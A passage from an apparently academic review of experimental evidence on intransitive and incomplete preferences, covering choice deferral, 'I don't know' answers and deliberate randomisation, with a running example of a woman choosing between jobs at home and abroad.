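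Studying whole rounds has drawbacks too. Five options make ten pairs, so there are 1,024 possible sets of answers, of which only 120 fit a ranking. An experimenter would need 256,000 answers to see each set 25 times on average, compared with 250 to see each pair 25 times. The method can also miss a cyclic preference that changes direction partway through a round. Suppose someone picks x over y and y over z, and the cycle then reverses before the last question. She picks x over z, and the round looks transitive.

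Birnbaum devised two further tests of independence in 2012. Cha, Choi and colleagues, including Regenwetter, objected in *Reply* (2013) that nobody knew how often those tests would give false alarms. They also reported that the tests' results didn't replicate within the same participant.

### Two models of the same cycle

A cyclic preference and a transitive one can even produce the same choice frequencies. Suppose the woman picks x over y with probability

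P(x, {x, y}) = 2e^v(x) / (2e^v(x) + e^v(y)),

and similar formulas favour y over z and z over x. If v is the same for all three jobs, she makes each of these choices two-thirds of the time, which is a majority cycle.

One interpretation is that her preference is cyclic because the appeal of a job depends on which job it is compared with. In pairwise comparisons, job x seems twice as attractive as y, y twice as attractive as z, and z twice as attractive as x.

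Alternatively, she may like to mix her answers. In a perturbed-utility model, a person chooses the probabilities p themselves to maximise

Σ v(a)p(a) − C(p),

where C(p) is the cost of that particular mixture. If C(p) is Σ p(a) ln p(a), the result is the logit model. Subtracting p(x) ln 2 from the cost makes x more attractive in the mixture and gives the formula above. The values of the jobs don't affect each other in this model, so economists call it transitive.

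Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove that this equivalence is general. Their nontransitive model gives each option a strength that can depend on the values of everything on the menu. They make the following assumptions:

- The strengths are never negative, are never all zero and change continuously with the values.
- People choose each option in proportion to its strength.
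- The resulting probabilities satisfy cyclic monotonicity. Among other things, this means that raising the value of one option while the others stay the same never makes people choose it less often.

Any such model is equivalent to a perturbed-utility model with a convex cost function and a single best mixture for every set of values, and the converse also holds. Without the monotonicity condition, a nontransitive model could fit any choice probabilities, because an analyst could set the strengths equal to those probabilities.

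The proof deals with one menu at a time, so the cost function can differ from pair to pair. The example depends on this because the cost favours x against y but z against x. An analyst who insisted on the plain logit cost for every pair could rule out the majority cycle. A transitive model therefore needs considerable freedom to reproduce these cycles, and the analyst can't tell from the choice frequencies whether to allow it. Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest using decision times or brain imaging to tell the models apart, but note that this would require further assumptions about how such data relate to attention or to a preference for mixing.

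### Can it be rational to choose in a cycle?

The usual objection to cycles is that they can leave a person worse off. Suppose the woman holds A+, the improved offer abroad. She can't rank it against H, so she swaps it for H. She can't rank H against A either, so she then swaps H for A, which is the job she started with but without the raise.

Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argues that people with incomplete preferences can choose intransitively without suffering such losses. One way is to follow Bewley's inertia assumption and give up an option only for one they prefer. The woman then keeps A when offered H, keeps H when offered A+, and swaps A for A+. An interviewer who didn't know which job she held each time would record a cycle. But she can never trade her way from A+ to A, because she accepts only options she prefers to the one she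 holds, and her strict preferences are transitive.

This weakens the case for requiring both completeness and transitivity. If "preference" means whatever a person chooses, every forced choice reveals one, but a cycle of such preferences need not be irrational. If it means a judgement about which option is better, there is good reason for it to be transitive, but a person may not have such a judgement about every pair. *How vicious are cycles of intransitive choice?* lists situations, besides those involving incomplete preferences, in which a reflective person could have ethical or practical grounds for a rule that leads to cycles.

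Sequences of trades may also help to separate indecision from indifference. *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (Mandler, 2009) shows that swapping options a person is indifferent between never leads to a worse outcome, while swapping options she can't rank can. If the woman were indifferent between H and A, she would prefer A+ to H and refuse the first swap. If she can't rank them, she may swap A+ for H but should then refuse to swap H for A, even though she might have chosen A over H if she had never held A+. Someone whose choices vary only because of random errors has no reason to consider what she held before.

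This test works only if the woman remembers her earlier offers and tries to avoid a loss. She might also refuse a swap just because changing jobs is a nuisance. The interviewer's questions never give her a job to hold or trade, and according to Mandler, behaviour can't distinguish indifference from incompleteness when choices are one-off.

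## What happens when people may say they cannot decide?

So far the interviewer has accepted only "home" or "abroad", so a woman who can't rank the job near her family (H) and the job abroad (A) leaves the same record as one who prefers the job she names. The obvious remedy is to let her answer "I can't decide", but that would be evidence only of indecision, not yet of value indeterminacy.

Economists also have no natural way to pay subjects for the third answer, "I don't know". They distrust answers with nothing at stake, so when a subject says she prefers one gamble to another, they let her play the one she prefers for real money. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2004), in *Are preferences incomplete?*, trace the difficulty to incompleteness itself, which is an inability to compare options. This inability is a fact about a person's thinking, so her choices can't reveal it directly.

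Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, review several attempts to get round this. In the 1980s Cohen, Jaffray and Said made the choice themselves whenever a subject said "I do not know", and about 10% of subjects showed indecision. But a subject may also give up the choice because she is indifferent or likes leaving things to chance. In 2015 Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer asked subjects to compare a gamble with a rising list of sure payments and mark the rows where they were unsure. Across all the questions, 87% of subjects marked some rows. Subjects also had to name one amount at which they would switch, and only that amount affected their pay, so they had no reason to report the unsure range accurately, as Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) point out in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. Someone who would switch at $8 earned the same whether she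 claimed to be unsure between $7 and $9 or between $2 and $14.

### Paying people by their estimated preferences

Nielsen and Rigotti used a different kind of payment in an online experiment with more than 1,300 people, 639 of them in the main version. Participants compared gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One reference gamble paid $9 if the word was not a verb and $11 if it was, and the other paid $14 if it was not and $2 if it was. Each person compared both reference gambles with the same 25 gambles twice, once when they had to choose one and once when they could also answer that they ranked the two gambles exactly the same or that they didn't know how they ranked them.

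When subjects had the extra answers, an algorithm used their responses to predict which gamble they would choose in a question they had not faced, and they always received that gamble rather than one they had chosen. In one version, the algorithm estimated each person's attitude to risk to choose between a gamble paying $14 or $2 and one paying $9 or $5. It left out every question the person had answered with "I don't know".

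The woman would be in a similar position if she were briefing a recruiter who would later accept a job for her. The recruiter would learn something useful from a preference she is sure of but might learn something false from a guess, so she does better to pass when she is unsure.

This incentive is imperfect because the first version of the algorithm estimates a person's attitude to risk with a formula that assumes she has a complete preference in the end. A second version avoided the formula, but someone who believed that it started with unusually good gambles would have done better by hiding her preferences. Nielsen and Rigotti accept that neither version rewards honesty under every possible belief, but argue that people answered honestly in practice. The two versions produced statistically indistinguishable answers. Instructions may matter more than the version used. When a further 166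 people received a full explanation of the first algorithm, 31% of them said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 41% of those who could choose whether to read about it (p = 0.071).

In the main sample, 39% of subjects said "I don't know" at least once, but most used the answer rarely. Those who used it did so 3.3 times in 50 questions on average, and at most 17 times. Across all subjects, it accounted for 2.1% of answers in comparisons with one reference gamble and 3.3% with the other.

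Subjects said that two gambles were exactly the same in 4.5% of comparisons, more often than they said "I don't know". This is surprising because exact equality should be a coincidence, and some subjects may have meant only that the gambles were too close to tell apart. But they didn't use the two answers interchangeably. When a gamble was paired with itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Subjects also said "I don't know" about less similar gambles. Measured as a distance between payoffs, the gambles they couldn't rank were on average 6.3 from the first reference gamble and 9.2 from the second, compared with 4.7 and 6.0 for those they called equal. Rao and Kupper's model would miss this difference because it has a single "tie" answer for options close in utility.

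### What "I don't know" can mean

Laziness probably did more to add noise to the stated preferences than to inflate the number of "I don't know" answers, because clicking on either gamble at random would have been just as easy. If many bored subjects had said "I don't know" to save effort, the answer should have been quick and common. It was rare, and it took 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 seconds for a strict preference, although that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.076). When Nielsen and Rigotti asked people why they had used the answer, 75% said they didn't know which gamble they preferred and 17% said they didn't know how to compare the gambles.

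To check that people would admit indecision when they had reason to, Nielsen and Rigotti recruited another 200 subjects and hid some payoffs behind symbols. Subjects knew only that each symbol stood for an amount between $0 and $20. When both gambles paid $14 or the same hidden amount x, 93% said they were equal. When one paid $14 or x and the other paid $14 or a different hidden amount y, 36% said they didn't know. On two deliberately complicated pairs, about half said they didn't know. Overall, 76% of these subjects gave that answer at least once, compared with 39% of the earlier subjects. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that the 39% is a lower bound on incompleteness in more complex settings.

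The complicated pairs don't support that conclusion if incompleteness means value indeterminacy. In one of them, both gambles paid $5 if the word was not a verb. If it was, one gamble paid 6 + 5x − 2(y + 1) dollars and the other paid 8 − y + 3x − (2 × 3). The experimenters had set x to 2 and y to 5, so the payments were $4 and $3, and anyone who likes money would prefer the first gamble. Yet 51% said they didn't know. That was a sensible answer, but they gave it because they lacked information and some algebra, not because their values were indeterminate. The rise to 76% shows that people are willing to say they are undecided, and that they may say so even when their values settle the matter.

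In the main experiment, the most obvious missing information was how likely the word was to be a verb. If indecision about the gambles came mainly from imprecise beliefs, like the woman's doubts about whether the firm abroad would survive, people with precise beliefs should be undecided much less often. Nielsen and Rigotti found only a small difference. Among the 47% of subjects who were unsure of the probability they had reported, 43% said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. Subjects with a wider range of uncertainty were no more likely to give that answer.

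They then repeated the experiment with about 300 new people and told them the probability, which was one-third for some and one-half for others. Only 11% were now unsure of the probability, but 37% still said "I don't know" at least once. People who thought the odds were even gave that answer slightly less often (in 2.0% of comparisons, down from 3.0%), and those who put the chance near one-third gave it no less often.

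Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most of the indecision comes from imprecise tastes, here an imprecise attitude to risk. They reach this conclusion by elimination, but difficulty in calculating could also explain the indecision. If the chance of a verb is one-third, the gamble paying $14 or $2 is worth $10.00 on average, and the one paying $9 or $11 is worth $9.67. Someone with exact beliefs and exact tastes, who cares only about the average, should prefer the first, but she might not do the sum and might honestly report that she doesn't know.

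### Do reversals reveal hidden indecision?

People may also fail to notice that they are undecided, in which case offering a third answer won't help. Nielsen and Rigotti looked for this by comparing the two formats. When subjects had stated a strict preference though free not to, they picked the other gamble under forced choice 14% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti call these reversals "indirectly revealed" incompleteness. They found at least one in 95% of subjects, and 98% either reversed a preference or said "I don't know" at least once.

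The 95% figure is weak evidence, because almost anyone who answers this many questions will reverse at least once by accident. The average subject stated about 45 strict preferences. Suppose she has a complete ranking and slips on 3% of her answers. Each stated preference then has a 5.8% chance of being reversed (2 × 0.03 × 0.97), and the chance of at least one reversal in 45 is 93%.

The overall reversal rate of 14% is more informative. If independent slips caused all the reversals, the slip rate would be 7.6% of answers, well within the 4% to 13% that Birnbaum and Gutierrez estimated for choices between somewhat similar gambles. People in this experiment also made mistakes that indecision is unlikely to explain. When one gamble paid more whether or not the word was a verb, they failed to rank it higher 11% of the time.

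If unnoticed indecision caused all the reversals, and undecided people answered as if by flipping a coin, half of the preferences they stated while undecided would reverse. A 14% reversal rate would then require 28% of all stated preferences to be coin flips. People said "I don't know" in about 3% of comparisons, so they would be noticing only about one in ten cases of their own indecision. This is possible, but it is a lot to infer from the 14% figure.

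Nielsen and Rigotti's main evidence is a correlation across questions between indecision and reversals. The share of people who couldn't rank a gamble against a reference gamble correlated with the share who reversed a stated preference about the same pair, at 0.83 for one reference gamble and 0.80 for the other. A constant tremble would spread reversals evenly over the questions, so the correlation counts against it as an explanation.

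However, errors that become more common as options get closer in value would produce the same correlation. In the logit model with a slope of 1 per $1,000, a woman with fixed utilities reverses herself 1.3% of the time when two jobs differ by $5,000, 21% when they differ by $2,000 and 39% when they differ by $1,000. If she sometimes says "I don't know" because a comparison is hard, she will say it most often about the pairs she reverses most often, even though she has a complete ranking.

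The correlation also compares groups. It links the share of people who said "I don't know" about a question with the share of other people who reversed on it, so it doesn't show whether anyone who reversed was undecided. Ninety-four per cent of those who ever said "I don't know" also reversed at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti take this to mean that even people who sometimes notice their indecision miss some of it. But nearly everyone reversed, so error could explain this figure equally well. Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't distinguish such reversals from stochastic choice.

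Subjects compared every gamble with both reference gambles and the reference gambles with each other, so Nielsen and Rigotti could also check whether each set of three answers violated transitivity. Under forced choice, 4.0% of the sets did. When subjects had the extra answers, the rate was 1.7% counting only strict preferences and 3.3% including violations that involved indifference. Much of the improvement therefore disappears when those violations are counted.

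Under forced choice, 29% of the violations involved a pair that the same person had called equal or said she couldn't rank. Nielsen and Rigotti say this explains about a third of the violations. But 22% of the transitive answers also involved such a pair. If violations with other causes involve such pairs at that same rate, then indifference or indecision causes only about 9% of the violations.

### Paying to postpone

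Another way to put a price on indecision is to let people postpone a choice at a small cost. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) did this in *Are preferences complete?* with gambles and sure amounts of money. Applied to the two jobs, their design (as described by Costa-Gomes and colleagues) would let the woman commit today to H with a small bonus, commit today to A with the same bonus, or keep both offers open for a week without a bonus.

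If she prefers H or A, she should commit to that job and take the bonus. If she is indifferent, she should take the bonus with either job. She should give up the bonus only if she expects to gain something by waiting. The design is a small-improvement test in which the improvement is a reward for deciding now. Danan and Ziegelmeyer count people as undecided if they turn down both improved options, and conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Their estimates of people's aversion to risk largely held up when they allowed for incomplete preferences.

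The conclusion depends on what people hope to gain from the week. The woman may want to learn more by visiting the city abroad or talking to her parents. She may also expect her tastes to change. Suppose that when she decides, she will follow one of her two admissible utility functions, each with probability ½. The first gives H 20 and A 15, and the second gives H 16 and A 21. Committing to either job now gives her 18 on average. If she waits, she can take H in the first case and A in the second, for an average of 20.5. She should therefore turn down any bonus worth less than 2.5 points, even though she will have a complete ranking on the day she chooses.

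In *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, Dean and McNeill (2014) found behaviour of this kind in an experiment where people chose between menus of work contracts and then decided how much to work. Of their subjects, 48% strictly preferred to keep options open, and a model in which people are uncertain about their future preferences described both the menu choices and the work choices well. Paying to postpone a choice therefore does not prove that a person's preferences are incomplete.

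Refusing to postpone a choice does not prove that a preference is complete, because undecided people do not always want more time. Some dislike having to choose and might commit at once just to be finished with the question. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, found that whether people welcome having a choice depends on the options and how they rank them.

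Experimenters can also charge people for deciding instead of paying them to decide. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) charged subjects a small amount to select a specific option. Someone with a clear preference has a reason to pay, while someone who knows that she can't decide has less reason to. But an indifferent person has no reason to pay either, so the charge can't be used to tell indifference from being unable to decide, which was the purpose of the bonus for deciding now.

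### Deferral and consistency

Costa-Gomes and colleagues let people put off choosing between real goods. In two experiments, subjects saw menus of up to five headsets with similar prices and different strengths. One group had to pick a headset from every menu, and the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". Everyone then made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four won the headset they picked. A winner who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

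About 35% of those who could defer did so at least once, on close to half of the 26 menus with two or more headsets. This share leaves out 58 people in the first experiment who deferred on a menu with only one headset, roughly two in five of those who had the option and passed a comprehension quiz. Indecision between headsets can't explain those deferrals, because there was nothing to compare. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say that including these people would strengthen the main results, but the single-headset deferrals show how readily people defer for some other reason.

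One such reason is to learn more before choosing. Subjects in the first experiment could try out the headsets before their final choice, while those in the second could not. If they were deferring to learn more, they should have deferred more often in the first experiment. They deferred on an average of 3.8 menus in the first and 4.8 in the second, but the difference was not significant. This reply is helpful but incomplete, because deferring was also cheaper in the second experiment, and the lower price may have offset the lack of information.

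People who defer to save effort should do so more often on large menus, since comparing five headsets takes more work than comparing two, and late in the session, when they are more tired. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found neither pattern. Deferrers did score higher on a questionnaire about everyday indecisiveness, averaging 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.36 for people who never deferred.

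Costa-Gomes and colleagues mainly asked whether people choose more consistently when they don't have to choose, and found that they do, but only slightly once the menus they skip are taken into account. Among subjects who could defer, 71% never contradicted themselves in the choices they made, compared with 57% of those under forced choice. But people who skip some menus have fewer opportunities to contradict themselves. To correct for this, the researchers simulated people who choose at random from the same menus. A random chooser is almost never consistent over all 26 menus, but is consistent about 10% of the time over the menus on which the subjects who could defer actually chose. Subtracting the random choosers' success rates leaves 61% and 57%, a gap of 4 percentage points instead of 14.

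Among the third of subjects who scored highest for indecisiveness, 47% were consistent under forced choice, compared with 78% when they could defer. For the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. We would expect this pattern if forcing undecided people to choose makes them inconsistent, but indecisive people also defer more, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves.

Some of the inconsistency seems to have come from people who had not yet worked out what they wanted. Under forced choice, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by 5% with each new menu, while people who could defer showed no significant improvement. Ignoring the first five menus reduced the gap between the groups from 14 points to 8. Since nobody received new information between menus, Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people learned their preferences by thinking about them. They cite Amartya Sen's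 distinction between tentative incompleteness, caused by limited information, and assertive incompleteness, caused by unresolved conflicts of value. Only assertive incompleteness corresponds to value indeterminacy, and indecision that disappears after a few more menus is unlikely to be assertive.

The benefit of deferral may also depend on what people are choosing between. In a third experiment, with pairs of money lotteries, Costa-Gomes and colleagues found no significant overall difference in consistency between the group that could defer and the group that could not, although those who deferred made more consistent choices than the rest.

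### Recovering an incomplete preference from deferrals

An observer can use deferrals to estimate which options a person leaves unranked. Suppose the woman takes H over C, the job two hours from her family, and A over a worse job abroad, but defers whenever H and A are both available. Her behavior fits a simple rule in which she chooses if some job on the menu is at least as good as all the others, and defers otherwise. Under this rule, her deferrals show that she doesn't rank H and A, and her other choices show that she prefers H to C and A to the worse job abroad.

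Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared this rule with a complete ranking for every subject who deferred. The rule fitted better for 81% of them and perfectly for 30%. However, the comparison is biased against the complete ranking, because a person who follows one never defers. Every deferral therefore counts against it, even one by a woman who ranks all the headsets but wants to try them on first. The perfect fits are more impressive, because they require a person's choices and deferrals to follow a single pattern across all the menus.

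Deferral alone also doesn't show whether the options are unranked or equal. To separate the two, Georgios Gerasimou, who worked on the headset study, let people in a later experiment select several options from the same menu. A woman who finds two jobs equally good can then select both. In a treatment with free choice, she can also pay to defer, so she can express indifference and indecision in different ways. Gerasimou compared each person's answers with three models of stable preferences, which between them allow for ties and unranked pairs.

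About 55% of Gerasimou's subjects fitted one of the models well, with 33% of all subjects fitting a complete preference best and 22% an incomplete one. In another version of the analysis, the total was nearly 60%. The incomplete preferences often contained ties as well as unranked pairs, so some people do seem to distinguish the two. Ties made up as much as 19% of all comparisons on average, and forced choice would have hidden all of them. But more than 40% of the subjects fitted none of the models well, so neither a stable complete preference nor a stable incomplete one describes them adequately.

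Fitting such models is harder outside the laboratory, where an observer cannot choose which menus people see, as Gerasimou and his colleagues could. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that without this control, testing whether choices fit a preference becomes computationally hard once the preference may be incomplete. An observer with only a few of the woman's past decisions may be unable to check whether any incomplete preference fits them.

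Karni and Vierø, rather than rely on people's good faith, design payment schemes that would give them a reason to report truthfully how incomplete their preferences are, with separate measures for beliefs and tastes. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, infer indecision from people's choices instead of asking about it. They work out which choices under uncertainty a broad range of complete preferences could produce, and treat any other choice as evidence that the person can't rank the options. In their experiment, flexible models of complete preferences often failed to explain choices that departed from standard expected utility theory. This method doesn't depend on people knowing they are undecided, but a choice that none of these preferences could produce could still be a mistake.

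## What do immediate repetition and deliberate randomising show?

If the woman says "home" on Monday and "abroad" on Thursday, she may have slipped on one of those days, or her mood may have changed. Suppose the interviewer instead announces that the same question will come up three times in a row, and she answers "home", "abroad", "home". She knows the question hasn't changed and remembers what she just said. She may still have slipped, but it seems more likely that she is varying her answers on purpose.

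### Three identical questions in a row

Agranov and Ortoleva tried this in the experiment in which 90% of subjects switched between gambles when a choice was repeated at long intervals. Their subjects, 80 students, compared gambles that paid tokens according to the roll of a four-sided die. In some pairs one gamble dominated the other, meaning it was better whatever a person's attitude to risk. In "easy" pairs one gamble was clearly better without dominating. In "hard" pairs neither was clearly better. In one hard pair, the first gamble paid 38 tokens on three faces of the die and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two.

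Later in the session, subjects answered seven of the ten questions three times in a row, and the experimenters told them about the repetition. This time 71% switched at least once, almost always on hard pairs.

| Type of pair | Switched when repetitions were far apart | Switched when repetitions were in a row |
|---|---|---|
| One gamble dominates | 6% | 0% |
| Easy | 3% | 6% |
| Hard | 90% | 70% |

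Slips don't explain this pattern well. On the average hard pair, 41% of subjects switched within three consecutive answers. If each answer had an independent chance e of being a slip, the chance of a switch would be 3e(1 − e), so e would have to be about 16% on the hard pairs but about 1% on the easy ones. Someone who has misjudged a gamble has little reason to judge it differently a few seconds later, so even if people misjudge hard pairs more often, that probably doesn't explain the switching.

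Agranov and Ortoleva assume that a person's utility function stays the same during consecutive repetitions and that she gathers no new information between them. Under these assumptions, random-utility models and models of error predict switching only when the repetitions are far apart. That pattern describes 23% of the subjects, while 61% also switched during consecutive repetitions and 6% never switched. They acknowledge that their data don't rule out a random-utility model that draws a new utility function for every answer, even when the person knows the questions are identical.

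This exception matters for value indeterminacy. If the woman has two admissible utility functions, she could think of her parents at the first question and of the salary at the second. Nothing about her needs to change in between, because she could weigh the jobs either way at both questions.

### Do near and distant repetitions share a cause?

Agranov and Ortoleva believe that the same wish to vary one's answers causes both kinds of switching. Part of their evidence is that the two are correlated, but much of that correlation comes from the difference between hard and easy pairs. Among hard pairs, subjects who switched when a pair was repeated in a row also switched on it 54% of the time when the repetitions were far apart, compared with 40% for those who didn't.

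Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment while recording how people moved the mouse towards their answer. They found switching rates similar to those in the original experiment, 84% for distant repetitions and 65% for consecutive ones. The mouse took an equally indirect path each time when the repetitions were far apart, but a much straighter path after the first answer when they were consecutive. They infer that people plan all three consecutive answers at the start, but balance distant answers against each other over time.

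Planning would make the path straighter, but so would having just read the question. To balance their answers across repetitions that are far apart, people would also have to remember their earlier choices without having been told that the questions would return. Some of the switching between these distant repetitions looks more like error, since 24% of participants switched on at least one pair where one gamble dominated the other.

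In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) used different gambles with 109 students in Rome. When the repetitions were far apart, answers varied in 34% of cases for easy pairs and 38% for hard ones. When they were in a row, the figures fell to 20% and 27%. Manghi and colleagues attribute the difference to inattention and memory lapses, and treat most of the remaining variation as deliberate.

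Part of the fall may be arithmetic, because each pair came up four times when the repetitions were far apart but only three times when they were consecutive. Someone with a 10% chance of departing from her usual answer each time would give differing answers in 34% of sets of four but only 27% of sets of three. People also always answered the consecutive questions second, when they had more practice.

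### Why would someone mix on purpose?

Agranov and Ortoleva paid each subject for one randomly chosen round from the two parts, so a subject who varied her answers gave herself a chance of getting each gamble. Under expected utility theory, a mixture of two options is never better than the better of the two, so a person who prefers one gamble does worse by sometimes choosing the other.

Agranov and Ortoleva use a model called Cautious Stochastic Choice to explain why people mix anyway. In this model, a person with several utility functions works out what sure sum each option is worth under each function, then judges the option by the lowest sum. We can apply this to the woman's two admissible functions if we treat their scores as sums of money and average them to value a mixture.

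| Option | Family counted double | Pay counted double | Cautious value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job near home (H) | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Job abroad (A) | 15 | 21 | 15 |
| Coin toss between them | 17.5 | 18.5 | 17.5 |
| 60% chance of H, 40% of A | 18 | 18 | 18 |

She prefers the coin toss to either job, and likes a 60% chance of H best. If the interviewer promised to pick one of her answers at random and act on it, she would want to say "home" 60% of the time. Yet her preference is complete, because she can rank every mixture by its cautious value. With the same two functions, her preference was incomplete earlier because she ranked one option above another only when both functions agreed. Deliberate mixing is therefore compatible with an incomplete preference but doesn't require one, as *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) also makes clear.

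Subjects' own explanations don't settle whether they switched out of indecision or a taste for mixing. In a questionnaire after the 2017 experiment, nearly everyone who had changed their answer when a question was repeated in a row reported doing so, and 79% said it was deliberate. The original paper describes their typical reasons as hedging and diversification, which suggests a taste for mixing. According to the 2022 overview, however, most answers fitted the idea of not being sure what to choose.

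Wanting to diversify could also be a mistake. Owning half of each of two investments reduces risk, but a random draw that awards one whole gamble doesn't spread the risk. Someone who switches because she confuses these two cases is making a mistake, even though she switches on purpose. In 2002 Ariel Rubinstein found that people deliberately diversified their answers even when this left them with options that were worse in every respect.

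People also mix when the stakes are higher. When Agranov and Ortoleva multiplied the prizes on one question by ten, half of the subjects still switched. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) studied a German clearing house that asks university applicants for several rankings at once and uses only one of them, chosen at random. They found that 14% of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings with no strategic reason to do so.

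### Coin flips and ranges

Agranov and Ortoleva also offered subjects a simulated coin flip between the two gambles for one token (five cents), and 29% of subjects paid for it at least once. On hard pairs, 24% paid for it, compared with 8% on easy pairs and 4% on pairs where one gamble dominated the other.

Someone who draws a new utility function for each question should never pay, because she strictly prefers one of the gambles when she answers. Someone who is indifferent shouldn't pay either, because she can have either gamble for free. Even someone who wants a mixture could toss a coin in her head instead. But paying the fee frees a person from having to decide, so it is better evidence of indecision than switching is. Still, the fee was small, and the 4% who paid it on dominated pairs must have had some other reason, such as confusion or curiosity.

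How the experimenter describes the coin flip may also affect how often people choose it. In their 2022 overview, Agranov and Ortoleva report that 53% of subjects in one study took a free coin flip. In another study, people chose "I am not sure what to choose" less than 10% of the time, although that option also led to a random draw between the two alternatives.

In later work on "ranges of randomization", Agranov and Ortoleva let people set the probability of each option themselves. One option was an even chance of $20 or nothing, and the other was a sure payment that rose from row to row. More than three-quarters of subjects mixed the two options over a range of sure payments, which on average ran from $5.30 to $12.

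This works as a repeated small-improvement test. A range nearly seven dollars wide is too wide for exact indifference, but we would expect it from people who can't rank the gamble against any of these sums. A complete preference with a taste for mixing could also produce a range, though the cautious model can't. Shi and colleagues note that this model implies people never mix when one option is a sure payment.

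Attitudes to risk may also help explain why people randomise. Early results from Agranov and others indicate that the people who like to randomise over gains dislike doing so over losses. If they randomised because they couldn't compare the options, it isn't obvious why losses should be easier to compare.

### Randomising when the odds are unknown

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, offered people a choice between a gamble with known odds, one with unknown odds, and an even chance of getting either. They conclude that about half their subjects behaved consistently with a version of Bewley's model of imprecise beliefs. They argue that mistakes, distorted probabilities and differences too small to notice can't explain the pattern.

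Adeney gives a much lower figure for the same experiment, about 16%, but it refers to behaviour consistent with both incomplete preferences and a preference for randomisation. That description is narrower, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. Even the higher figure is weak evidence about value indeterminacy, which requires imprecise tastes.

### Paying to choose

Shi and colleagues criticise Cettolin and Riedl's design because people who wanted to randomise could do it in their heads and then name an option. In their own experiment, with 175 students in China, a random draw was free and selecting an option cost ¥0.10 (less than two US cents), so randomising mentally and then selecting an option cost more than taking the draw.

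Taking a free draw once doesn't distinguish indecision from indifference, but Shi and colleagues compared each bet with a range of sure payments or reference gambles. A subject can be exactly indifferent between the bet and at most one of these. In the study, 77.7% of subjects took the free draw at least once, and 64.6% took it two or more times in the same task.

For a bet with a 70% chance of ¥24, people randomised across a range of sure payments that was ¥1.35 wide on average. For a bet with a 25% chance of ¥80, the range was ¥4.74. The fee for choosing would explain only a small part of this. Compared with a random draw, choosing the better option gains a person half the difference in value between the two options on average, so the fee is worth paying once they differ by more than ¥0.20. Someone who knew exactly what the bet was worth to her would therefore randomise over a range of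 about ¥0.40, extending ¥0.20 on either side of that value.

If these ranges showed where people's preferences are indeterminate, people whose ranges overlap might switch between the two bets, and people whose ranges don't overlap should choose consistently. Shi and colleagues asked everyone to choose directly between the bets nine times. Of the 56 people with overlapping ranges, 28 switched at least once, as did 60 of the other 119. The rate was about 50% in both groups, so the ranges did not predict who would switch.

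Of the 96 people who had a range of sure payments for at least one bet, 49 also gave a bet a value outside its range in a separate task. Shi and colleagues conclude that people often randomise consciously, but that how they do it depends on the question format. People with a weaker desire for control also had wider ranges, so a free draw may reflect how someone feels about making decisions as well as what her values leave undecided.

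### Mixing an option with one's own mixture

Adeney's experiment tries to separate these motives by asking people what they think of the mixtures they have made. In the first stage, participants saw two lotteries and either mixed them with a slider or chose between them ten times, with the proportion of times they chose each lottery setting the mixture. In the second stage, they mixed one of the original lotteries with their own mixture. At either stage, they could instead accept a random mixture they hadn't seen.

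Suppose the woman gives H a weight of 70% and A a weight of 30%, and the interviewer then offers her H and this mixture. Adeney derives a different prediction from each of three explanations:

- If she has a taste for mixing, the mixture was the best thing she could have made, so she should keep it and put no weight on H. Adeney also accepts a weight of 10%.
- If her weights reflect a noisy preference, which Adeney calls stochastic choice, then 70% means that she prefers H to A. The mixture lies between them in value, so she should again give H more than half of the weight.
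- If she is uncertain of her preference, she should opt out in the first stage, and do so again in the second.

Adeney analysed 676 of the 900 participants, excluding those who failed comprehension questions or opted out of an entire stage. Opt-outs made up roughly 10% to 15% of first-stage answers. Between half and two-thirds of the other answers put all the weight on one lottery, so there was no real mixture to offer in the second stage. The next table covers the remaining answers. In one version of the slider task, Adeney reminded people that one of the second-stage lotteries would be their own mixture.

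| Explanation that fits | Slider | Slider with reminder | Ten choices | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic choice | 75.7% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 59.6% |
| Taste for mixing | 14.8% | 23.7% | 11.4% | 18.2% |
| Neither | 20.2% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 32.3% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some answers fit both explanations. Adeney concludes that stochastic choice is the main reason people mix and that fewer than 15% of answers fit a taste for mixing. The second claim doesn't hold for the version with the reminder, where the share was 23.7%, significantly more than random answers would produce. Some people may have wanted their mixture but failed to recognise it when it came back.

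The 75% figure also overstates the support for stochastic choice. Adeney's test counts every even mixture as stochastic choice, whatever the person does next, and about 30% of the mixtures were even. Without them, the share that fits stochastic choice drops to between 65% and 69%, compared with 55% for random answers. An even split is also the most natural answer for someone who can't rank two options, so the test misclassifies many of the people who might be undecided.

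### What "stochastic choice" includes

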